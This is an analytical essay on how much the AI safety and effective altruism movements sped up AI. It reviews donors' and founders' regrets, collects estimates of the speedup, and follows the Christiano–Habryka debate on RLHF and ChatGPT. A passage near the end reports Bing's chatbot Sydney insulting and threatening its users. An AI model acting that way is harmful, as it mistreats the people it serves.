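Yudkowsky accepts that warnings can backfire. In the February 2023 interview, he gave himself and MIRI some credit for the world not being completely unaware of the danger ahead. But he thought the interview itself would probably do more harm than good, because listeners would rush to act on clever ideas. He added that "Don't make things worse" was not much of a message when you were drawing people's attention to the field.

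At a gathering of LessWrong readers in 2024, the journalist Julia Longoria asked Yudkowsky whether he was pleased to see his ideas enter the mainstream. She was making *Good Robot*, the Vox series from which The TED AI Show took its episode. Some of the people at the gathering worked for companies such as OpenAI. Yudkowsky sounded disappointed. He said he had been trying to stop things from going terribly, and they were going terribly. He also said, "I did not get the thing I wanted." His answer suggests regret at failing to prevent something, but he did not say he had caused it.

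### Paying for the companies

Donors and investors have had to think about their part more concretely, because they can trace it to specific payments. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-chief executive Alexander Berger mentioned the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI overall. Berger said that well-meant warnings could have done harm, and that he had not seen effective altruists grapple much with that possibility. He did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the effect, if real, was clearly bad.

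Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who invested in DeepMind, went into more detail in September 2025, in the comments on a LessWrong essay. The essay had argued that Anthropic's founders acted as moderate accelerationists, and that Tallinn and Moskovitz had helped them by investing early. People often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if he is so worried about it. He called this "a fair criticism from the FDT perspective", but denied what he thinks critics usually imply, that AI would have come much more slowly if he had kept his money.

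Under functional decision theory (FDT), roughly, you choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way you do. One worried investor who turns Anthropic down may change nothing, because another will take his place, but all the worried investors might change something if they turned it down together. The two people who phoned for an ambulance at the same moment were in the same position.

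But Tallinn's other remarks suggest that even a joint refusal would have achieved little. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without investors like him Anthropic would most likely have taken venture capital from the start, as other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did. He thought it might even have got a better price for its shares. He had the impression that the founders avoided venture capitalists at first because they did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If that is right, a refusal by the worried investors could have pushed Anthropic to sell products sooner.

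Tallinn found it plausible, though he wasn't sure, that Anthropic attracted some of its first employees by pointing to investors who shared their concerns. This help with recruitment may matter more than the money. A company that asks people to trust its intentions benefits from having owners who are well known for worrying about AI, which an ordinary venture fund can't provide.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Jaan Tallinn had cited Dai's refusal as an example of functional decision theory, but Dai replied that he hadn't relied on the theory. He suspected that people differ too much in temperament and values for one person's choice to stand in for many others'.

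Tallinn also defended his general policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly, which is also when shares in AI companies pay off best and he can give more. The shares therefore work a little like insurance. He had spoken to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around the time of the Anthropic investment, and he hesitated because investing might signal approval. But he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

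Tallinn has pointed out that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. His money came after DeepMind had started, so any credit or blame he gets for its existence has to rest on his advice and reputation.

### Building the models

Habryka's most specific charge concerns RLHF. A language model trained only on internet text just continues whatever text it is given, so it is hard to sell. RLHF trains it to answer questions. In January 2023 Habryka guessed that research on RLHF had been "pushing on a commercialization bottleneck", and so had caused a huge rise in investment and perhaps an arms race between Microsoft and Google. His notes from October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, had warned that RLHF would lead to new products and bring a lot of money into AI. This happened within months, but the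 timing alone doesn't show that investors would have stayed away without RLHF.

Christiano, who did much of the early work on RLHF, defended it in an essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and Habryka made his own case at more length in a comment underneath. But Christiano conceded that critics would have a better case against the safety-motivated people who helped to train large language models in the first place. This moves the blame from a safety technique to the building of the models it was applied to, and from Christiano's own project to work that Amodei and others led at OpenAI.

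A participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* made a similar argument in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Because of OpenAI, this person wrote, everyone now knew how to build models like GPT-3 and knew the scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. This was drawing in new companies and promising new profits, which would bring more investment. There were also now two leading AGI labs to coordinate instead of one. The same person said OpenAI had made all of this happen faster, but granted that it would presumably have happened eventually and that more labs would probably have appeared before it mattered.

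Habryka also thought a lot of alignment work looked "very suspiciously indistinguishable from capabilities research", meaning research that makes AI more powerful. He blamed incentives, because researchers who describe the same project as both win respect from effective altruists and from the wider field. If he is right, some of what the movement counts as safety work is really capabilities research. He gave no examples in the notes, so it is hard to tell how much.

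### Harm and regret

Habryka worried in October 2022 that much of what he had done in recent years had made the world worse. His main example was making LessWrong more respectable, which might have narrowed what people could discuss there. He mentioned his contribution to the movement's other problems only in general terms. Out of context, his worry could be mistaken for a confession of having sped up AI.

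Habryka gave up a substantial project when he acted on his doubts and closed the offices. Lightcone had been spending about $110,000 a month on rent, food and contractors, and some 500 to 600 people had used the place. AI timelines were only part of the reason. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruist causes, had collapsed in November 2022 amid a huge fraud. Habryka did not see this as a freak event, and it destroyed much of his remaining trust in the movement. He also suspected his own motives, because his social world was becoming more professional and he felt alienated from it. He knew that people in that position often invent elaborate rationalizations for preferring things as they used to be.

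A member of the Lightcone team called the offices an investment in "an ecosystem we later came to regret investing in". This is among the plainest expressions of regret anyone in the movement has published. The team still went on to run a similar project, Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley where it charges for most things and is choosier about whom it supports.

Among company founders, Demis Hassabis has come close to an admission. He told his biographer Sebastian Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). The exact words are uncertain because the source is a summary of a podcast in which Mallaby recalled the conversation. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders insisted on a ban on weapons and an independent committee to oversee AGI, and Mallaby accepts that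 Hassabis has since not fully kept the military promise. But the explanation for the failure is the race, which now includes China and makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone. Hassabis was not saying that he should never have founded DeepMind, although it helped start the race.

Employees rarely go even that far in public. In the 2021 discussion, someone who had worked at OpenAI for over five years wrote that the question of whether the company was increasing the risk had made them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times", and that newer colleagues were suffering from it too. The writer did not say what they had concluded. Another researcher, who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, said that insiders with a bad impression of OpenAI feel constrained in what they can say, and conflicted because many now work for a competitor.

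Others have no regrets. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote, in reply to the same essay as Tallinn, that joining had seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and still did. The employee had written down in advance some events that would be reasons to quit, and said none had happened. Another participant recalled that Moskovitz had sincerely believed Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. When the participant asked several Anthropic employees about this, some said that holding back might have been the company's general strategy for a time but had never been a commitment.

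### Do the benefits count too?

In March 2026 the argument came up again in a forum discussion of capacity-building, which means recruiting, training and supporting people who want to prevent catastrophes. The Lightcone offices were a typical example. One participant wrote that, loosely speaking, the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all results of capacity-building. The participant said that capacity-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date" if you count them, but that it wasn't clear you should.

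Even Habryka thought this went too far. He still found it quite plausible that the movement's net effect was negative, but he no longer thought it obvious. He argued that anyone who blames the movement for everything the three companies did must count its achievements just as generously. Because of the movement, there are people with a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons, and others now turn to them for advice on what to do. He thought this possibly outweighed the harm from the acceleration.

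This is a fair accounting rule, but it doesn't settle which total is larger, and Habryka gave no figures for either. He hadn't withdrawn his earlier opinion that the effect on timelines was large.

Another participant agreed with him about the accounting but disputed the size of the effect. On this view, a world without the movement would have gained too little time to make society much better prepared, and would have faced the dangers "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". People could have less time to prepare even though AGI would arrive later, because preparation only begins once someone has noticed the problem. If AGI came three years later and people started to worry ten years later, they would have seven fewer years to get ready.

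The reply works only if nobody else would have warned about AI's dangers in the meantime. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence before MIRI existed, and ChatGPT would have frightened some people no matter who built it. The argument that other people would soon have founded companies like DeepMind may also apply to the warnings.

Some defenders of the movement care more about who builds AGI than about when it is built. One LessWrong user agreed that Yudkowsky had changed the course of events by helping OpenAI and DeepMind become leaders in the field, but considered this a clear win because the alternative was AGI built by the finance industry or by companies like Facebook that gave no thought to the dangers. Another user argued that when worried people refuse to work on powerful AI, the main effect is to leave the work to people who worry less, and the delay is small by comparison. Both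 arguments can hold even if the speed-up was large, provided that the worried builders behave better than the people they displaced.

Habryka judges new projects by where they send people. He expects a project to do harm if it mostly moves talented people into jobs where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and to do good if it puts people in a position to help others understand what is happening. By that standard, the movement has done a great deal of both harm and good. The participant who doubted the size of the effect added that it should matter less from now on, because so much money and talent are now entering AI for reasons unrelated to safety.

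## How many years do people think the movement took off the timeline?

When Habryka closed the Lightcone offices, he called the movement's effect on AI timelines "quite large" but gave no number. Most numerical estimates come from online comments, several of them posted under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* in 2023. They are guesses, usually a sentence or two long, and few people explained how they reached theirs.

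### Five years, or forty?

The commenter who asked Habryka whether he meant 6 to 48 months or more than a decade thought that AGI would have come less than 48 months later without the movement. They doubted that the movement had given serious work on AGI a ten-year head start, but thought their estimate would hold even if it had.

Another commenter was "very angry about what happened" and thought the speed-up was "around five years in expectation". This means an average of the possible speed-ups, weighted by how likely each one is, so the commenter may have been very uncertain about the true number. The commenter gave no reasons for the estimate.

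One participant found an expected speedup of ten years "quite extreme". This person didn't think AGI was bound to come soon whatever anyone did, so the details of who did what could matter quite a bit. But they gave only about a 3% chance that people close to the rationalist community had sped up timelines by more than ten years. That is compatible with an expected speedup of five years, but speedups of more than ten years can't account for much of it. Even a 3% chance of a forty-year speedup would add only 1.2 years to the average.

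The forty-year figure comes from someone who helped revive LessWrong after a quiet period around 2016. They were surprised to see people say five years, because they "thought people were thinking 10-40". This was their impression of what others believed, and nobody in the thread defended it. The same person doubted that five extra years would be worth giving up LessWrong's entire history, including its explanation of the alignment problem.

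### Guesses from other discussions

On the Effective Altruism Forum, at around the same time, a commenter thought effective altruism might have taken "a couple counterfactual years" off the time to a catastrophic AGI. In the same discussion, someone imagined two versions of a world without Yudkowsky. In one, nobody thinks about AGI for decades. In the other, somebody much less worried about safety takes it up three to five years after he did. The writer meant only to show how unclear the history is, but the second version is much easier to believe, because the first would also require a world without Goertzel and Kurzweil.

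*What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, another 2023 forum discussion, began with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. One participant worried that the grant might have sped up the race by even 0.001%. (Over twenty years, that is less than two hours.) Another replied that the true figure was probably far higher, but that the money mattered little compared with the work of effective altruists employed at OpenAI. This person guessed that such employees had brought AGI forward by 6 months to 3 years, though they said most people they talked to would guess less. They didn't think most of those employees were there because of the grant.

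A LessWrong commenter estimated in 2023 that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have appeared 3 to 7 years later, but called this "just my eyeballing". The commenter thought that few organisations could have made the same bets, and that fewer still would have made them soon.

At the low end, *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* argues that the plausible alternative to the safety-minded companies "isn't a slower timeline". It describes a later takeoff in its imagined world, so its estimate is close to zero but not zero. The commenter who asked Habryka what he meant allowed that the movement could have delayed AI on net, but no estimate of a net delay has turned up.

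| Figure | Who and when | What it counts | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 years | Commenter on the Lightcone post, 2023 | What the commenter supposed others believed about the rationalists' effect | None |
| More than 10 years, with 3% probability | Commenter on the Lightcone post, 2023 | Effect of people close to the rationalists on timelines | An early AGI was not inevitable, but a decade is extreme |
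| About 5 years in expectation | Commenter on the Lightcone post, 2023 | Effect on timelines | None |
| Less than 4 years | Commenter on the Lightcone post, 2023 | Arrival of AGI, supposing a ten-year head start | Late starters would have better hardware |
| A couple of years | Effective Altruism Forum commenter, about 2023 | Effective altruism's effect on the arrival of AGI | None |
| 3 to 5 years, or decades | Effective Altruism Forum commenter, about 2023 | When someone other than Yudkowsky would have taken up AGI | Illustration only |
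| 6 months to 3 years | Commenter in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, 2023 | Effect of motivated employees at OpenAI | Their work mattered far more than the grant |
| 3 to 7 years | LessWrong commenter, 2023 | Date of something like ChatGPT, with and without OpenAI | Few others could or would have made the same bets |
| Close to zero | *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, 2025 or later | Arrival of AGI, with and without the movement | Someone notices anyway that larger models work better |

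Newer numbers are scarce. In the March 2026 argument about capacity-building, people disagreed about whether the effect was large or small, not about how many years it came to. Surveys have also asked effective altruists when they expect AGI (the median answer in one poll was 2035) and whether it is acceptable to work at an AI company, but the answers don't show how much they think their movement changed the date.

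### How much of the spread is real?

Much of the gap between six months and forty years exists because the figures measure different things. The guess about OpenAI's employees is about how much difference they made, given that the company existed. The estimate of 3 to 7 years is about how much sooner a product arrived because OpenAI existed. It would apply to the movement only if OpenAI would not have existed without safety advocates, and the evidence for that is weak. The two figures also can't be added together, because the employees' work was part of OpenAI's.

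Guesses about how much the movement as a whole sped up the arrival of AGI range from close to zero to about five years, with a small chance of more than ten.

A shift in forecasts can suggest a much larger speed-up. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. The essay blames OpenAI's research for leaving alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though it adds that the forecasters may have overreacted. But forecasters also change their dates when they learn a problem was easier than they had thought. If ChatGPT mainly showed people how far the technology had already come, most of the twelve-year shift would simply correct a bad forecast.

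Another argument is that the usual guesses are too low because they leave out the founding of the AGI companies. One participant in a LessWrong exchange said that safety advocates had done a fairly small share of all the work to make AI more capable, but a larger share of the work done by people who took AGI seriously. Because there were so few such people, the participant said, safety advocates ended up helping to create the AGI companies. Another participant replied that helping to create those companies is itself capabilities work, and that if it is counted, the movement did "a very significant fraction" of the past decade's total.

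The reply is right that it would be strange to count an engineer's week at Anthropic but not the decision to start the company. But a share of the work doesn't translate directly into years. Suppose the movement did a third of the work over ten years. If nobody had replaced it, everyone else would have needed fifteen years to get as far, so the speed-up was five years. If other people had done half of the movement's share in those ten years, they would have needed twelve years in total, so the speed-up was two.

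The two participants also disagreed about how easily others could have stepped in. The first participant thought that newly persuaded people speed up AI much less today because belief in AGI is now common. The second participant thought that most researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become respectable. In the second participant's view, people who work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like are still rare, and they show everyone else what to build next.

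### Would someone else have tried it within a decade?

A commenter on the Lightcone post saw no argument for a speed-up of more than ten years. The commenter argued that unless hardware stopped improving, computing would get cheap enough for someone to try "the AI stuff that is happening today within a decade".

Video games and other large industries would have paid for better chips even if nobody cared about AGI. As the price of an experiment falls, more people can afford it and they need less faith to fund it. Suppose a language model costs $5 million to train and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. Ten years later the same training run costs about $300,000, which a university laboratory or an eccentric millionaire could afford. The commenter who thought the delay would be under 48 months used to do "somewhat fringe AI stuff for funsies", and was almost certain that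 they and many others would have noticed the opportunity in a world without the movement.

The ceiling could be a little too low. It applies to AI as it stood in 2023, so any later speedup from the movement, for instance through Anthropic, would add to it. Chips would also have improved somewhat more slowly without the AI companies' money.

A more serious difficulty is that people often fail to try things they can easily afford. AlexNet is the standard example. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that countless companies could have paid for such a system years or decades earlier, but the cost of the computing had to fall to about $1,000 before any researchers were fanatical enough to bother. If large language models had also needed to get that cheap, the wait for a $5 million training run would have been about thirty-one years at the rate in the example above. Someone who believes that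 only the safety movement was fanatical enough to act sooner could reach a figure between 10 and 40 years this way.

### Work that owed nothing to the movement

The history of the field makes such a long wait hard to believe. Much of what went into ChatGPT came from people who were trying to read handwriting, recognize pictures or translate text:

- In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network, the type later used in AlexNet, to read handwritten digits.
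- In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network that could remember things over long sequences, which companies later used for speech and translation.
- In 2003 Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal published a neural network that learned to predict the next word in a text, the task on which language models still train.
- In 2012 Hinton's group in Toronto built AlexNet.
- In 2014 Bengio's group introduced attention, which lets a translation program look back at the words that matter most for the one it is about to write.
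- In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer around attention, and tested it mainly on translation.

A commenter on the Lightcone post listed seven people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong: Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Schmidhuber, Alex Graves, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis. That is surely right, and several were well-known researchers before the forum opened in 2009. But they might not have done the same things at the same time. Sutskever worked at Google before he helped found OpenAI. If he had stayed, he would still have been one of the world's best AI researchers, but he might have waited longer for permission to spend millions of dollars on a language model.

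The strongest case that the movement changed the date therefore rests on OpenAI's decision to make language models very large, with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. But Google and Baidu were already exploring scale in 2017. A Google team trained language models with up to 137 billion parameters, although only a small part of the network was active for any one word, and Baidu researchers reported that errors fall predictably as training data grows. Neither company was waiting for the price to drop to $1,000. Google already had the transformer, the chips and the money, so without OpenAI it would probably have built something like GPT-3 within several years. Google's later giant models are weaker evidence of this, because by then it had seen GPT-3 work.

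People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether AGI will come sooner, because they have different views of what sets the pace. The commenter who estimated 3 to 7 years contrasted two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In the first, the price of computing alone determines when AGI comes, so OpenAI didn't change the date, only what happened before it. In the second, AGI needs a series of discoveries and expensive bets, made roughly one after another, so making one bet early brings forward everything after it. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second, so counted most of those years as lost.

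*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is closer to the first, but its late starters also have some luck. In the story, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI safety. This lets chip production grow very quickly once companies want to train huge models. Without that deal, the companies might have run short of chips just as they were catching up, and AGI would have come later.

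## How much did ChatGPT and its training method speed things up?

In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued about how much the release of ChatGPT and the method OpenAI used to train it sped up AI, a much narrower question than the effect of the whole safety movement. Their estimates range from one to sixteen weeks, far less than the guesses of years. They showed more of their reasoning than most, and their steps are public, so anyone can replace a doubtful step and see how much the answer changes.

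### The defence and the charge

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the kinds they rated highly. He expected this to run into problems once the actions became too hard to judge, and he wanted to study remedies, such as AI systems that help the human judges. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in what might go wrong later. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection.

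The first project went surprisingly well. A mid-2017 prototype with a small language model did not, and a larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first proper language-model version in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. He refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and other people at OpenAI built it into them.

He responded to the charge that this made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems by writing that "RLHF is just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought somebody else was bound to do it by then. He also disliked slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to lobbying against a simpler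 tax code so that the public would hate taxes more.

Habryka replied in the comments that he was very confused. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and as far as he could see, RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited RLHF with most of that. He also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had earlier argued that a lack of RLHF could not be holding back sales, because if it were, people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on RLHF. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to do RLHF eventually and had thought it valuable to do it early.

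Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk to ordinary users rather than to serve software developers, and making it very easy to try. He also thought people had not noticed how good language models already were, so they were astonished when they first tried one. He expected public perception to catch up anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

### From $10 billion to sixteen weeks

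Christiano asked how much money was going into AI altogether. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion in startups and other new organisations and the rest inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that roughly half of this variation depended on which products took off. By that estimate, $50–125 billion depended on products, and $10 billion was 8–20% of that. This share seemed reasonable to him for what he considered by far the biggest AI product in years.

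Christiano had not realized that Habryka was counting so broadly. He was happy to accept $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that such an increase could bring AGI forward by 1–2 weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought AGI forward by 1–4 weeks.

Habryka thought this money would do more harm than most because much of it would go directly into attempts to build AGI. He weighted it 3 to 5 times as heavily, though he was very uncertain about that figure. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by this weight gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and he expected the new money to attract more investment. With these factors included, his estimate was closer to 8–16 weeks.

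Neither of them explained how a percentage becomes a number of weeks, but a simple model can do it. Suppose that investment grows at a continuous rate *g*, so that after *t* years it has multiplied by e^(*gt*). Now suppose that ChatGPT raises it by a fraction *f* from the start. Investment will then reach every level earlier than it would have, by the time that ordinary growth needs to supply the same increase. If that time is Δ, then (1 + *f*)e^(*gt*) = e^(*g*(*t* + Δ)), and so

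Δ = ln(1 + *f*) / *g*

If investment doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69. An extra 2% shifts the curve by 0.029 years, or 1.5 weeks, and an extra 5% shifts it by 3.7 weeks. If investment grows by only 30% a year, *g* is about 0.26 and the shifts are 3.9 and 9.7 weeks. The same percentage increase shifts the curve more when growth is slow, because ordinary growth takes longer to produce that increase. The table also includes increases of 6% and 25%, which are the ends of Christiano's range multiplied by Habryka's weights of 3 and 5.

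| Yearly growth in investment | 2% more | 5% more | 6% more | 25% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9 weeks | 9.7 weeks | 11.6 weeks | 44.4 weeks |
| Doubling | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks | 4.4 weeks | 16.8 weeks |
| Tripling | 0.9 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 10.6 weeks |

Christiano's estimate of 1–2 weeks is about what the model gives if investment triples every year. He may instead have assumed slower growth and then lowered his estimate because AI needs more than money. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks fits investment doubling every year, even without his worry about racing.

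The formula assumes that growth is steady, that the increase is permanent, and that AGI arrives when investment reaches some fixed level. Under the last assumption, diminishing returns don't change the result, because the same investment still buys the same progress, only sooner. But some steps, such as building a chip factory, take time no matter how much money is available. If AGI depends on those steps, its arrival date shifts by less time than the investment does.

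The size of the speedup depends heavily on whether the increase in spending lasts. Suppose AI progress depends only on the total money ever spent on AI, that spending doubles every year, and that ChatGPT adds 5% to one year's spending and nothing after that. At the end of that year, AI is almost two weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Four years later, the total is sixteen times larger but the extra money is the same amount, so the lead is less than a day.

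One commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. The commenter calculated that if four big technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI in a year, each could hire about 55,000 people for it, when their whole workforces were only 100,000 to 200,000. But a smaller total would help Habryka's argument, because his $10 billion would be a larger fraction of it. Out of $100 billion it would be 10%, which with yearly doubling comes to a speedup of about seven weeks before any weighting.

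### Can a hundred things each be worth $10 billion?

Early in the exchange, Christiano objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would add up to far too much. He wrote that AI investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, how well transformers worked, and many other things, and that all of these together had to explain 100% of the variance in investment, not 100,000%.

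He later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances add up to the total, but their effect sizes don't. The standard deviation of a quantity is roughly its typical distance from the average, and the variance is the square of that. Suppose 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by about $10 billion. In billions, each has a variance of 10², or 100, so together they have a variance of 10,000. The square root is 100, so the total typically varies by $100 billion rather than $1 trillion, because in any given year some causes push up while others push down. So there could be a hundred events as important as Habryka thought ChatGPT was. Habryka replied that he had also been thinking of the math a bit wrong.

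This makes $10 billion possible, but it is far from showing that the figure is correct. The real causes are not independent either, since there would have been no GPT-3.5 without OpenAI and no ChatGPT without GPT-3.5. Another commenter pointed out that when several causes are all necessary, their separate effects can add up to more than the total effect. For example, Google might not have spent its extra money if OpenAI had never shown that RLHF worked, or if Google had had different leaders.

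Christiano thought this reflected an older disagreement between him and Habryka. He tends to think that technologies follow from fundamentals such as cheap computing, while Habryka thinks more depends on chance. Christiano suggested asking how much money the release had brought forward in time, and by how long.

His own view of GPT-4 helps answer that. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks later. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, as John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024, so ChatGPT's success can't have sped up its training. If GPT-4 would have got everyone's attention in March anyway, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by fifteen weeks, close to the top of Habryka's range. But without the excitement over ChatGPT, OpenAI might have released GPT-4 later or only to developers.

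### Would copying good answers have worked as well?

Habryka and Christiano agreed that much depended on what OpenAI could have done without RLHF. The alternative was supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of good answers and train a model to produce similar ones. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained this way on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka thought good examples would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control over the model, for instance in stopping it from saying controversial things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, supports him on one point, explaining that safety, politeness and tone are hard to teach through examples because no single answer is correct.

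Comparing two models that OpenAI had sold comes close to testing this. According to the company's description, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), it trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on the model's own answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, using reinforcement learning against a reward model. Text-davinci-003 came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

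Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested six OpenAI models on 21 language-understanding datasets in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. The RLHF model matched the supervised one on most tasks but did worse at judging whether a text is positive or negative and whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers concluded that RLHF makes answers more human-like without adding much understanding.

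The differences were larger when people told the models what to do without giving examples. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared them on 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. When the prompt included four worked examples, the supervised model classified 91.6% of the reviews correctly and the RLHF model 87.2%. Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the supervised model's. The RLHF model could also write rhyming poems, which the supervised model mostly could not. But its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the supervised model. Scale had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for the RLHF model, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the test without examples was closer to how people would use ChatGPT, because ordinary users rarely write four worked examples before asking a question.

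OpenAI's experiment favours RLHF more clearly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank models' answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, then trained it further with RLHF on the rankings. The contractors preferred the final model to the largest supervised one about 73% of the time. Human evaluators in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also strongly preferred RLHF models to supervised ones, for both summaries and helpful conversation.

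A preference of 73% is large, but more human work went into the RLHF model. It started from the supervised model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts, and was then trained on rankings for another 33,000. If the contractors had spent that time writing more examples, the gap might have been narrower. The experiment also gives little support to the idea that only RLHF could keep a model from being offensive. The supervised model was the least toxic one Ouyang and colleagues tested, although raters liked its answers least, perhaps because they were short or broken.

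In the discussion under Christiano's essay, people who had used the models disagreed about how much RLHF had improved them. One, who worked with OpenAI's models most days of the week, had seen the big improvement when the supervised model replaced plain GPT-3 and a much less clear one when RLHF arrived. Another had run small Turing tests on the supervised model, with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT better within a day of its release. The training method may not explain all the differences they saw, because OpenAI could have made other changes to the later model.

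For much of 2022, many readers of OpenAI's documentation believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. Some studied its odd habits as effects of RLHF, until a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, pointed out that OpenAI had used supervised training. A participant in a later discussion, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*, said the misunderstanding had lasted ten months. If RLHF had an unmistakable effect, somebody would probably have noticed its absence, though these readers may have had no RLHF model for comparison.

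Schulman is the best placed to judge. He led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Schulman said one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. With several rounds, in which people edited the model's answers and trained it on the edited versions, "you could have gotten pretty close but it would have been non-trivial". He added that this process would be a bit more like reinforcement learning. He also said adding a chat window to text-davinci-003 would have come decently close, although that model was less accurate about its own limits.

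Christiano was probably right that OpenAI could have made something like ChatGPT without RLHF, though it would probably have taken more work, as Habryka said. If the extra work had taken a few months, GPT-4 might have come out before the chatbot.

### What happened with Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft gave its search engine Bing a chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney and insulted or threatened its users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka saw Sydney as new evidence because, if Branwen was right, the next best method had just failed. He called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

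A participant in the same discussion agreed with the guess about RLHF but thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a chatbot that Google had built without RLHF. Habryka was sceptical and offered to bet that with only more supervised training, Sydney would keep failing far more badly than ChatGPT. Someone else remarked that average scores on tame tests are a poor guide to how a product will behave with hostile users. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison by Ye and colleagues, since a company that fears embarrassment cares most about a model's worst answers.

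Microsoft later confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4, and Schulman's account of GPT-4 makes Sydney weaker evidence than it seemed. He told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, in 2022, used its full instruction-following training, including reinforcement learning. These versions were sometimes amazing but also made things up and gave "pretty unhinged outputs", so RLHF alone did not make an early GPT-4 fit to sell. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept Bing's chatbot on the market, so "unviable" was too strong.

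### Who else would have done it?

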